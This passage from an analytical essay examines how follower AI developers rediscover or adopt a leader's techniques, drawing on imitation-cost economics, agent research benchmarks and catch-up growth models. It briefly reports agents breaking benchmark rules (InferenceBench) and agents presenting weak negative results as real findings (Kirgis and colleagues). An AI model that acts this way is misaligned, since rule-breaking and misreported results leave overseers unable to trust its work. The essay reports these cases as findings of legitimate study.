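These imitators saved about a third of the cost, while in the example, a follower that knows all five techniques saves more than four fifths. Knowing the answer saves less when most of the money goes into construction. The example would match Mansfield's 65% if building and checking a technique cost about 34 times as much as testing a candidate, instead of three times.

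An AI technique needs no new factory or marketing campaign, so its imitators might save more than a third. Automated researchers could increase the saving because they are already good at writing code. If building and checking fell to half a unit while a test still cost 1, the leader would spend 102.5 and a follower that knew the five would spend 7.5, or 7% of the leader's cost instead of 17%. The cost would not fall that far if the final check included large training runs.

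The saving could also be smaller in AI, because all 48 innovations were products, which a competitor could buy and take apart. A training recipe is more like a manufacturing process, and the follower sees only the finished model. Mansfield found in related work that firms were more reluctant to send processes abroad than products, because they thought it much harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process. A leader in AI might have the same difficulty telling whether a follower had copied its training recipe.

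Patents did little to protect most of these products. Mansfield gives estimates for 33 of them, and for 23 of those the patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20%. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years. Imitation costs varied widely between products, depending partly on how much of the original cost had gone into research, so the average of 65% is a poor guide to any single technique. The average also reflects the work of human engineers in industries where a pilot plant could take years to build.

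### Agents that start from a description

AI agents, models that can write and run code over many steps, are very good at reproducing published results when they have the original code. CORE-Bench tests this by giving an agent the code and data behind a published paper and requiring it to rerun everything and get the same results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in CORE-Bench in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. A follower seldom has both the code and the data.

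*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had only a description of the technique, or no description at all. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs (the chips that train most AI models). Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. Each record has public code and an explanation of what changed.

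The researchers turned each of 19 successive records into a task. An agent received the code of the previous record and had to match the speed of the next one. It had no hint in some runs, and in others it had pseudocode (an outline of the new program in near-code), a prose description, a short mock paper, or some combination of these. Its score was the share of the human speed-up that it recovered, so if one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent that got down to nine scored 50%. The 6,840 runs took about ten hours each on average. The ranges below cover five ways of organising the agent's search.

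| Model | Prose description | Mock paper | Pseudocode | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 16–26% | 12–25% | 40–43% | 24–46% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6–10% | 9–20% | 7–20% | 24–41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9–19% | 15–24% | 13–23% | 14–26% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3–14% | 6–34% | 5–18% | 10–31% |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. A prose description hardly helped, even though it identified the direction and the right candidate. Pseudocode, which also supplies part of the implementation, helped o3-mini most. DeepSeek-R1 tended to do worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote code that crashed. In early 2025, then, a large part of the difficulty was implementing a technique, even when the agent had been told what to implement.

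Errors also accumulated. When o3-mini had all the hints but had to build each record on its own earlier code, it recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third. It had recovered about 60% of the second when it started from the human code. A real follower also has to add each technique to its own software, so one badly built technique can make the next harder to use.

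Those models are now well over a year old. Scores for 2026 models on the same 19 tasks are hard to find, but *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models on 26 tasks. These tasks involve writing GPU kernels, the small programs that do the core calculations when a model trains or runs. Each agent attempted every task twice, once with an expert's design and once without. The design explained the main idea, how the data should move and some low-level tricks, but included no code or tuned settings.

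One task concerns Muon, an optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. The obvious method rewrites a large rectangular matrix after each of five updates. The expert's method combines the updates on smaller square matrices and applies them to the large one only twice. This method is easy to state, but an agent has to think of it and then write code that preserves the saving in computation.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote correct kernels for all 26 tasks, with and without the expert's design. Being given the design raised their average speed-up from 1.69 to 2.49 times, which cuts the running time by a further third. An AI judge scored how fully the code of all five models in the experiment carried out the expert's design, and the average rose from 57 out of 100 without guidance to 70 with it. The strongest agents had thus largely overcome the crashes that held back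 the 2025 models, but they still gained a lot from knowing the design and left part of it out.

A list of candidates helps some agents more than others. *InferenceBench* (2026), which has agents speed up the software that runs a language model, compares a prompt that lists the options with one that doesn't. Without the list, GPT-5.4's speed-up fell from 5.08x to 2.62x. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well either way (2.25x with the list, 2.54x without), though it broke the rules much more often without it. Both agents could name the main alternatives unprompted but usually settled on the most familiar program without testing the others, so a better list would have made little difference to that choice.

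All these experiments fix the agent's budget and compare the results. They don't show how much larger a budget an agent without hints would need to do as well as one with hints. It might need twice the budget, or it might never do as well.

### Agents that start from a score or a question

A follower without a description of a technique may still know what it wants to improve. Agents have become very good at searching for improvements when they can measure their progress. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

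Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it is not a real-world training speed-up. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative. Even so, much of the gain may come from applying well-known optimisations quickly and thoroughly. That skill is very useful to a follower, but it differs from finding something that only the leader knows.

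The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test, because nobody yet knows how to set the next record. In *Progress over Points* (2025), OpenAI's o3 started from the best code of August 2025 and beat it within 90 attempts, partly by doing some of the optimiser's arithmetic at lower precision. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mainly by improving GPU kernels. Its developers count it as the third AI system to improve the record, after two that gained 0.9% and 1.3%. In less than a year, agents had gone from struggling to reproduce old records to setting new ones. But the gains were small compared with the competition's earlier progress, which had made training about 28 times faster, and they came from code optimisation, where a program can measure every attempt within minutes.

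Without a score to improve, agents have to decide for themselves what counts as progress. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, took 30 published studies of how language models behave and gave agents the research question, the data and the evaluation criteria. They withheld the experimental design and the findings. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. (The answer is that accuracy is highest when it is near the beginning or the end.)

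Each agent's score, out of 100, combined how many of its claims matched the study with how many of the study's claims it found. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, scored 46.7, and an agent running GPT-5 scored 41.9. The same agent's score on the same task varied a great deal between runs. Most of the experiments took place in August 2025, so the scores are out of date as a measure of current ability.

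The agents' mistakes are more useful than their scores. Most came from planning the research and drawing conclusions, not from writing code, so even an agent that codes very well can waste a whole series of tests. One study asked whether models show racial bias in medicine. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, put back a single label, and compared the models' answers. None of the agents thought of this. They added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, and two of them scored zero.

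*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) used newer models and got much better results. Its system, Station, lets six agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 choose their own projects, exchange messages and read each other's papers. The agents were given the main questions and experimental materials of three conference papers, but not the findings, and they had no internet access. The researchers divided each paper's findings into ten to twelve parts and counted how many the agents recovered.

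| Question | Station | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Does an AI that plays a box-pushing puzzle form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time, remember and forget? | 41.9% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 14.4–20.6% |

The other systems were OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2 and the open-source AI Scientist-v2. They used models from the same set and had the same amount of experiment time as Station, so much of the difference in results came from how the work was organised. Station has a supervising agent that discourages the others from abandoning a project early, and it makes them stop regularly to consider whether a human researcher would care about their work. Without these two features, Station's result on the puzzle question fell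 from 75.8% to 57.9%. A follower that downloads a strong model doesn't automatically get a research system that uses it this well.

Station's agents did better on the first findings in a chain than on those that depended on earlier ones. For example, they found signs of planning inside the puzzle player but missed that it plans both forwards and backwards. They spent a lot of effort on questions that experts consider minor. An author of the original planning study rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave three quarters a 1 or a 2 out of 5.

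Tests of individual research decisions support the same conclusion. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and had Claude models propose a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the work, rated the proposal from Anthropic's best model above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' proposals higher only about 20% of the time.

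Automated researchers are therefore still weak at choosing a direction, the step that outside knowledge shortens most. It does least to shorten building and running experiments, but agents have improved enormously at both. A small amount of information about the leader's work could help a follower with automated researchers more than one with the same number of human engineers, since the agents can do most of what remains. If agents learn to choose directions well, part of that benefit will disappear, although a good hint will still save the compute that a wider search would use.

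### From the tests to a real follower

Agents may have read the answers in training. The speedrun records are public, as are the studies in *FIRE-Bench*, whereas a leader's secret technique should not be in a follower's training data. If memory raised the agents' scores, the tests exaggerate how well they would rediscover something secret. (A stolen model that had trained on the leader's internal documents would be an exception.)

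Some evidence suggests that memory did not help much. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the risk but note that DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini failed to reproduce the records' speed-ups accurately. Wang and colleagues compared studies of similar difficulty published before and after their models' training data ended, and found that the agents did not consistently do better on the earlier ones. On the hardest tasks the agents did better on the later studies, although some groups in that comparison contained only two papers.

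Station did best on the question whose answer had been public longest, in a paper presented in 2025. But the other systems used models from the same set and recovered less than a fifth of that paper's findings, so remembering the paper can't fully explain Station's result. In a separate project, Station's agents studied how one model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for cats, to another through training data containing only numbers. They found that the effect grows and then shrinks as the trainable add-on in the second model gets larger. Du and Chung report that human researchers published the same pattern after the training cutoff of the agents' models. This is about as close as these experiments come to rediscovering something the agents didn't already know.

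Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose a more direct check. After an agent achieves a result, fresh copies of the same model try to match it using the starting information and any web pages the agent read, but none of its experimental results. If a copy succeeds, the experiments were unnecessary, and the answer might have come from memory or reasoning. In two trials on real datasets, none of 96 copies succeeded, and the researchers calculated that the true success rate was probably below 5%. But in a packing puzzle, a copy found two solutions without the earlier experiments.

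The two trials are less impressive than the figure suggests. The copies had to match a table of 16 values, eight of which were measurements they were not allowed to make. Without those measurements, few copies were likely to succeed. The method would be more informative on something like an optimiser, where a model might remember the answer from its training data.

Another difficulty is that results from small experiments may not hold at larger scale. The speedrun trains a model with 124 million parameters in minutes, and Wang and colleagues excluded any study that needed large-scale training or more than 24 hours on modest hardware. Some techniques do carry over, such as Muon, which Moonshot AI used to train its much larger Kimi K2 model. In another experiment, Anthropic's agents looked for ways a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the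 weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The costs in the worked example change if some techniques fail at scale. Suppose that ten candidates pass the small test, that each costs 3 units to build and another 20 to check at large scale, and that only five pass that check. The leader spends 100 + 30 + 200 = 330. A follower that knows which five work spends 5 + 15 + 100 = 120. It saves 210 units instead of the original 95, because it avoids five expensive failures as well as the small tests. Knowing that a technique works in the leader's largest model therefore saves a follower more than knowing only that it works in a small one. But the follower still spends six times as much as it did in the original example,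 and nearly all of the increase is compute.

Even the agents without hints had help that a follower might lack. Someone had already picked a question with an interesting answer and prepared the materials for studying it. Stephen Chung co-wrote both Station and the planning study, so the team knew which materials would be useful. A follower that sees a better model from the leader may not know whether the improvement came from the optimiser, the data or simply more compute. It has to choose a question before it can start the kind of work these agents did. The studies in *FIRE-Bench* and Station also produced findings about how models behave, while a follower mostly needs techniques that improve models.

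A follower can use any technique that gives the same improvement as the leader's. *FIRE-Bench* and Station give no credit for a different discovery of equal value, so their scores could understate what agents can achieve. Such discoveries seem to have been rare among the 2025 agents. Only 5 to 11% of the claims that Wang and colleagues marked wrong were plausible alternatives, and most of the others contradicted the study or were unrelated to the question. The speedrun tasks accepted any method that made training faster, but agents without hints recovered less than a fifth of the human improvement. The 2026 agents have found new improvements to the same code, so a current follower would probably do better, at least where it can test an idea in minutes.

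## When repeating the leader's research is wasted effort

Rediscovering a technique can be a sensible use of a follower's compute even if it takes as much compute as the original discovery did. If the leader keeps a valuable technique secret, the follower may have no better option. Whether the work is wasted depends on what else the follower could have done. The phrase "duplicated work" makes this easy to miss because it covers three different problems.

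When a follower repeats the leader's research, the world does the same work twice to get one technique. The economist Charles Jones describes ideas as nonrivalrous, meaning that one person can use a cryptographic method without getting in the way of anyone else who uses it. In principle, then, one discovery is enough for everybody. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI probably repeated much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models. That duplication was a loss to the world, but OpenAI kept its method secret, so neither company could have avoided the work by looking it up. The leader's past spending doesn't change the follower's best choice.

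Duplication doesn't mean that the world does too much research. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) models an economy in which companies duplicate each other's research. The economy still does too little research unless the duplication is extremely strong and interest rates are very high.

The follower also wastes effort when copies of its own automated researcher pursue the same idea. If forty copies all test the same change to the optimiser, the follower learns little more than it would from a few tests.

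The remaining problem is that compute and staff time used on an old technique can't go into a new one. East Germany's industrial espionage seems to have displaced some of the country's own research in a similar way. The follower can avoid this problem, and can keep copies of its automated researchers from repeating one another's work, because it decides what they work on.

### A test for waste

Rediscovering a technique is wasteful if the follower could get it by transfer with less effort, or if the same effort on new techniques would yield more.

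In the earlier example, where five of 100 candidates work, a developer with no information uses roughly 23 units for each technique it finds, while one that already knows a candidate works uses roughly 4.

Adopting a published technique takes the follower 4 units and rediscovering it takes 23, so rediscovery wastes 19. This could easily happen by accident, since an automated researcher may know nothing about papers that came out after its training unless it looks for them. Searching the literature before each project takes very little effort by comparison.

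It is harder to judge whether a secret technique is worth rediscovering. Suppose the follower can't hire anyone who knows it or get it any other way, and so has to search for it. If the follower has no idea where to look, it has to search among all the candidates and can't choose between old techniques and new ones. It spends about 23 units on each technique it finds, and may never learn which of them the leader already had. If a hint narrows the 100 candidates to 20, finding each of the leader's techniques takes only 7 units. A new technique would then have to be more than three times as valuable to be the better choice.

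In the catch-up equation, a technique adds the same amount to the follower's stock whether or not the leader already has it, so novelty has no extra value, at least while the follower is trying to catch up. The leader has also probably found many of the easiest and most useful techniques first, so rediscovering those is likely to yield more progress for the same effort than looking for techniques nobody has found. Rediscovery is therefore most attractive to a follower that is far behind, and becomes less attractive as the follower approaches the leader and runs out of old techniques to find.

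If someone is about to publish the technique, the follower can spend 4 units later instead of 23 now. Rediscovering it would take 19 more units and only get the follower the technique sooner. Suppose the technique saves 2 units a week on training runs. Rediscovery is then worthwhile only if the follower gets the technique at least about ten weeks before it could have the published version running. A company in a close race might value each week far more highly. But outsiders seldom know when a technique will be published, or whether it will be. A follower with several developers ahead of it can wait with more confidence, since any of them might publish.

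### More researchers and the exponent λ

Growth economists have a standard way of describing what happens when more people do research at the same time. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, criticised models in which a larger research effort always means faster growth, because the record of industrial economies doesn't fit them. His alternative includes an exponent, λ, that reduces the return to extra researchers:

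new techniques per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the amount of research labour, A is the stock of existing techniques, and δ is a constant that sets how productive research is. The exponent φ determines whether existing techniques make new ones easier to find (φ above zero) or harder (φ below zero).

If λ is 1, a hundred times as many researchers produce a hundred times as many techniques a year from the same stock. If λ is 0.75, they produce about 32 times as many. If λ is 0.5, they produce only ten times as many, so each researcher is a tenth as productive as one in the smaller group.

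Jones and Williams call this the "stepping on toes" effect. It can be accidental, as when two researchers unknowingly make the same improvement to inkjet printing, or intentional, as when companies race for a patent. In their model, each company ignores the extra duplication its own research causes, because the cost falls mostly on others. A follower that runs a million copies of one automated researcher can't ignore duplication, because it pays for every repeated experiment. It is also better able to prevent repeats than an industry is, and has no reason to make its copies race each other for patents.

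Nobody knows λ well, even for human researchers. Sequeira and Neves (2020) did a meta-analysis, *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, because published results vary so much that the size of the effect is hard to judge. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

The 100 candidates help to show how λ can be below 1. Suppose each copy of an automated researcher tests one candidate without knowing what the others have picked. The table gives the average number of different candidates the copies test in total.

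| How the copies choose | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone assigns the candidates to avoid repeats | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Each copy picks at random | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 80% of picks fall on the same ten favourites | 7.6 | 28 | 90 |

Going from 10 copies to 100 multiplies the number of candidates tested by 10 if someone assigns each copy a different candidate (λ = 1), by 6.6 if the copies pick at random (λ = 0.82), and by 3.7 if they favour the same candidates (λ = 0.56). A shared bias can therefore bring λ close to 0.5 on its own. With 1,000 copies, coordination hardly matters, because there are ten copies for every candidate and most must repeat a test. When a workforce outgrows its supply of ideas, λ falls towards zero however well the developer organises the work.

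Shared favourites do less harm if they are good. If four of the five working techniques are among the ten favourites, 100 biased copies find 4.2 of the five on average, while copies that pick at random find 3.2. If the favourites are no better than the other candidates, the biased copies find only 1.4.

### Whether automated researchers have the same ideas

A human research community has some variety without planning for it, because its members have different training and tastes. Copies of one model have the same weights. They can still give different answers, since a model picks its words partly at random and each copy can start from different instructions, but their most common answers may well be the same.

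Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, looked for this in AI research itself. They took papers from three major machine learning conferences, sorted them into areas by what they cited, and gave sets of five related papers to four research-agent systems, each run with six open-weight models in turn. The instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The agents produced 37,802 usable ideas.

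Tang and Yang then used a language model to convert each idea and each human paper into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. AI ideas from the same area had an average similarity to one another of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (0.92) than later human papers building on the same work were (0.88).

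Ideas from different models or systems had similarity scores of 0.81 to 0.84, nearly as high as ideas from the same one. If this holds for the leader's and the follower's automated researchers, the follower will rediscover many of the leader's techniques without trying to, and will repeat many of the leader's failures. Using several models at once would do little to prevent this.

The comparison may overstate the problem. Authors and reviewers had filtered the human papers for novelty, while the AI ideas were raw proposals. Models also tend to write in a uniform style, which could raise their scores. The six models were small, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. A later version of the paper, which covers 12 scientific fields, adds GPT-5.4. Its ideas resembled papers that were cited about as often as the later human work, but they still covered a narrower range.

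In that version, about 90% of the AI ideas used a method that was absent from the five starting papers, but only about 10% involved a new research question. The shortage of new questions is less worrying for a follower than for science in general, because a follower mostly wants better methods for goals it already has. However, a method missing from the five papers may be well known elsewhere.

Giving each copy different information doesn't always prevent repeats. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one future research direction for each of 24 researchers in three areas of AI. Even in this small group, some suggestions were similar enough to count as the same idea.

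Two researchers with the same idea may still get different results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each. The agents proposed directions that closely matched the human authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets, presented weak negative results as real findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The human authors rejected both resulting papers. Another copy of the agent could do useful work by picking up one of the abandoned ideas and testing it properly, even though the idea would be counted as a duplicate.

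*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* makes a similar argument about companies. When success is uncertain, some duplicate research is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success, but competition can lead companies to duplicate too much.

Retrying a technique after a failed test is much more worthwhile if the follower knows that it works for the leader. Suppose a bug or a bad setting ruins half of all tests of techniques that work. If the follower knows that the leader uses a technique, a second attempt after a failure has a 50% chance of success. If 5% of untested techniques work, a first attempt at one of them has a 2.5% chance. When the follower doesn't know whether the failed technique works for anyone, a second attempt has only about a 1.3% chance, so the follower should try a new technique instead.

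### Assigned directions and shared notes

A developer can reduce duplication by starting each copy in a different place. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how this worked in Anthropic's 2026 experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours. Each ran its own experiments but could post findings to a shared forum and download the others' code.

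Each of these nine agents had started from a different, loosely worded research direction. Another team of nine, without assigned directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. To see why, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. The agents with directions stayed spread out, while those without quickly crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

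The shared forum didn't prevent the crowding and may have contributed to it, since an agent that reads about another's high score has a good reason to try the same approach. Shared memory can keep agents from repeating an experiment exactly, but it doesn't necessarily lead them to try new approaches.

In development tests, the best way for agents to share findings was to copy every finding into each agent's own workspace, where it could browse them all. Keyword search worked less well, because an agent found only what it already knew to look for. Nine agents can read everything the others write, but a workforce of a million would need summaries or separate teams, and some agents would probably still repeat each other's work.

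More detailed instructions made the results worse. When Claude generated a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily towards a few methods, again including self-training, and many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice. Agents did better with a vague direction and the freedom to change course after a bad early result.

This comparison covered two teams on one automatically scored problem, so luck could explain part of the difference. It also gives no value for λ, because both teams had nine members. Estimating λ would require running the same problem with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents and measuring how the output grows. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) adds some indirect support for variety. It tested research agents on eight machine learning problems and found that those that explored broadly did better. On several problems, more variety in the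 code an agent tried was associated with larger improvements. But the study measured variety within a single agent's work, and more capable agents may simply try more things.

Anthropic's staff supplied the starting directions in the weak-to-strong experiment. A follower could take some of its directions from what it learns about the leader. If it hears that the leader has improved its optimiser, data filtering and reinforcement learning, it can assign a group of copies to each. This would reduce crowding among the copies as well as the number of candidates they have to test. A single hint could increase crowding if the follower sends every copy after it.

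### What a follower learns by repeating research

The test for waste counts only the technique that the research produces. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that companies also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. A company that has worked on a problem itself can better judge which outside results to believe, what they depend on and how to adapt them. If so, a follower that spends 23 units rediscovering a technique it could have copied for 4 may also need fewer units to copy the next ten.

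Economists traditionally expected companies to do less research when their results leak to competitors, because the company can't keep all the benefits. Cohen and Levinthal showed that leaks can have the opposite effect, because a company with more to learn from competitors gains more from the research that enables it to learn. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, say that a company can exploit its competitors' knowledge only through its own research. They also cite a 2004 study which found that research speeds up both innovation and technology transfer, and that estimates which ignore the effect on transfer greatly understate the value of research to society.

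In the catch-up equation, this would make c, the speed of adoption, depend partly on the follower's own research. In the earlier example, with g at 0.2 and c at 0.4, the ratio of the leader's stock to the follower's settled at 2. If the follower cuts its research and g falls to 0.1, the ratio rises to 2.25. If the cut also lowers c to 0.3, because the follower has become worse at using what it hears, the ratio rises to 2.67. More than half of the increase from 2 to 2.67 comes from the follower's reduced ability to learn.

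The argument needs some adjustment for automated researchers. A human engineer who rediscovers a technique remembers what they learned, but a model's weights don't change when it runs an experiment. The next copy is no more skilled unless the follower has kept the lesson, such as in notes for later copies or training data for the next model. Wen and colleagues point out that automated researchers record every failure by default, and that the logs could be used to train later researchers or help them avoid the same mistakes. A follower that throws the logs away loses most of the benefit that Cohen and Levinthal described.

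A follower that downloads or steals a strong model also gets much of the general research skill that a company in 1989 had to build through its own projects. The model won't have experience with the follower's own data, chips and software, and the follower can't get that experience from anyone else. Reproducing a few of the leader's techniques from scratch might be a good way to gain it, but reproducing all of them would be very expensive.

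Independent rediscovery can also produce a variant that the leader missed. A developer that copies a recipe also copies choices that may have suited only the leader's chips, or that the leader never tested. If it works out the method itself, it has to make those choices again and may make better ones. *The road not taken*, a theoretical study of competition in research, finds that in a large class of models, the market always invests too little in trying different approaches to improving production processes. A follower that tries its own approach could therefore benefit the world more than it benefits itself, even if it ends up with a technique that the leader already has.

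If different companies' models propose ideas as similar as those in Tang and Yang's study, automated researchers may find fewer variants than people would, and the follower would have to steer its researchers away from the obvious approaches. When a technique is published, the follower would usually do better to use 4 units to adopt the existing version and the other 19 to test changes to it. The hope of finding a variant is a stronger reason to rediscover a secret technique, because the follower has no existing version to start from.

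## The compute and skills a follower needs to use a technique

A developer can know exactly how a technique works and still gain little from it if it lacks the chips to train a model large enough for the technique to help, the right data, or software that can run it reliably. Nelson and Phelps's catch-up equation, in which a wider gap always means faster growth, does not account for these requirements.

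### A catch-up equation with a ceiling

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared that equation with a logistic version, which can produce the S-shaped curve of an epidemic. (The final version of their paper came out in Benhabib and Spiegel's 2005 handbook chapter.) In the logistic version,

follower's growth = g + c(1 − A/T)

As before, T and A are the leader's and the follower's stocks of techniques, g is growth from the follower's own research and c is the speed of adoption. The original term for the gap, T/A − 1, has no upper limit, but the new one, 1 − A/T, never exceeds 1. Adoption therefore adds at most c to the follower's growth, which can't exceed g + c. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that technologies far ahead of the follower's own may be harder to adopt, for example because they suit a country with far more capital.

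The table compares the two versions for a follower with g = 0.2 and c = 0.8.

| Leader's stock divided by follower's | Follower's growth, original version | Follower's growth, logistic version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 7.40 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 79.40 | 0.99 |

If the leader grows at 0.6 a year, the follower eventually grows at the same rate in both versions. The leader's stock settles at 1.5 times the follower's in the original version and at twice the follower's in the logistic version.

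Now suppose the leader's growth rate rises to 1.2. In the original version, the ratio settles at 2.25. In the logistic version, it never settles, because the follower can't grow faster than 1.0 however far behind it is. Its lag eventually lengthens by about two months every year, even though it is no worse at research or adoption than before. A follower whose g + c is below the leader's growth rate falls behind for good unless it can raise g or c. This could easily happen in AI if the leader's research loop speeds up first.

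Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the logistic one fitted the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up with the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

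They don't claim that the 22 out of 27 is a formal test, since they estimated the threshold from the same countries. Those countries probably also lacked much besides schools. But other economists have also concluded that a follower may never catch up. In the model in Stokey's *Catching up and falling behind* (2014), a developing economy either keeps pace with the frontier or stagnates at a low level of technology that doesn't depend on the frontier. Which happens depends on its policies and where it starts.

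### What comes with an automated researcher

A country below the schooling threshold in 1960 needed decades to get above it, but a follower that downloads a strong research model gets a great deal of expertise in a day. If expertise alone determined c, every follower with access to such a model would soon be well above the threshold.

But c also depends on compute, data and engineering infrastructure, and none of these comes with the model. Using the model adds to the demand for compute, because a chip running a copy of the automated researcher can't run an experiment or train the next model at the same time.

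Data can be hard to move to where the chips are. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and global problems, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so each engineer carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives.

Infrastructure is more of a problem for developers that can't buy the usual chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese AI chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable compared with Nvidia's. Based on Chinese job advertisements, it guesses that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to run models but rarely for the initial training of large ones, though Zhipu trained an image-generation model entirely on domestic chips in early 2026.

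Automated researchers can probably help more with infrastructure than with the other two shortages, because they are best at writing and fixing code. They might improve the software for a Chinese chip much faster than a human team could. Someone would still have to test it on a large cluster, since many failures in big training runs appear only when thousands of chips work together. A follower short of chips would have fewer chances to find and fix these failures.

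### Techniques that need large training runs

Some techniques are worth much more to a developer with a lot of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* when they tried to account for a decade of progress in language models. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train a model to the same performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

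They began with a small Transformer and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They tested five kinds of component:

- the activation function, which determines how each artificial neuron responds to its input
- the method of tracking word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range
- the schedule for changing the learning rate during training
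- the optimiser

They then measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components saved less than a factor of two. With the Transformer itself included, all the changes together saved a factor of 7.9, much less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate gains. A follower that values each of the leader's techniques separately may therefore overestimate their combined gain, because a technique may add less once the others are in place.

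The savings were far too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain, so Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of model size. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, the architecture that Transformers replaced, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy accuracy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to the compute that developers used for notable models in 2023.

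| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute | Share of total gain (logarithmic) | Does the gain depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times | 72% | Yes |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times | 12% | Apparently not |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% | |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. By this measure, 88% of the progress they could explain came from two changes whose value depends on scale. For a very small training run, they estimate that algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than hardware did. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped small ones.

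The smaller a follower's training runs, the more this hurts it. According to Gundlach and colleagues, developers' compute grew about 4.1 times a year, and with that growth the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 63% a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute gets an advantage about 2.2 times smaller than the leader's. If switching to the Transformer cuts the compute the leader needs by a factor of 1,000, it still cuts what the follower needs by a factor of about 450. The follower's tenfold disadvantage in compute becomes a 22-fold disadvantage in what that compute can achieve. With a thousandth of the leader's compute, the follower would get an advantage about 11 times smaller.

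These figures come from extrapolating experiments on tiny models, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that they are sensitive to the exact trend for LSTMs, which nobody has tuned as carefully as Transformers. The study stops in 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and describes techniques that every serious follower already has. The leader's next important technique might depend on scale much more or much less than the Transformer did.

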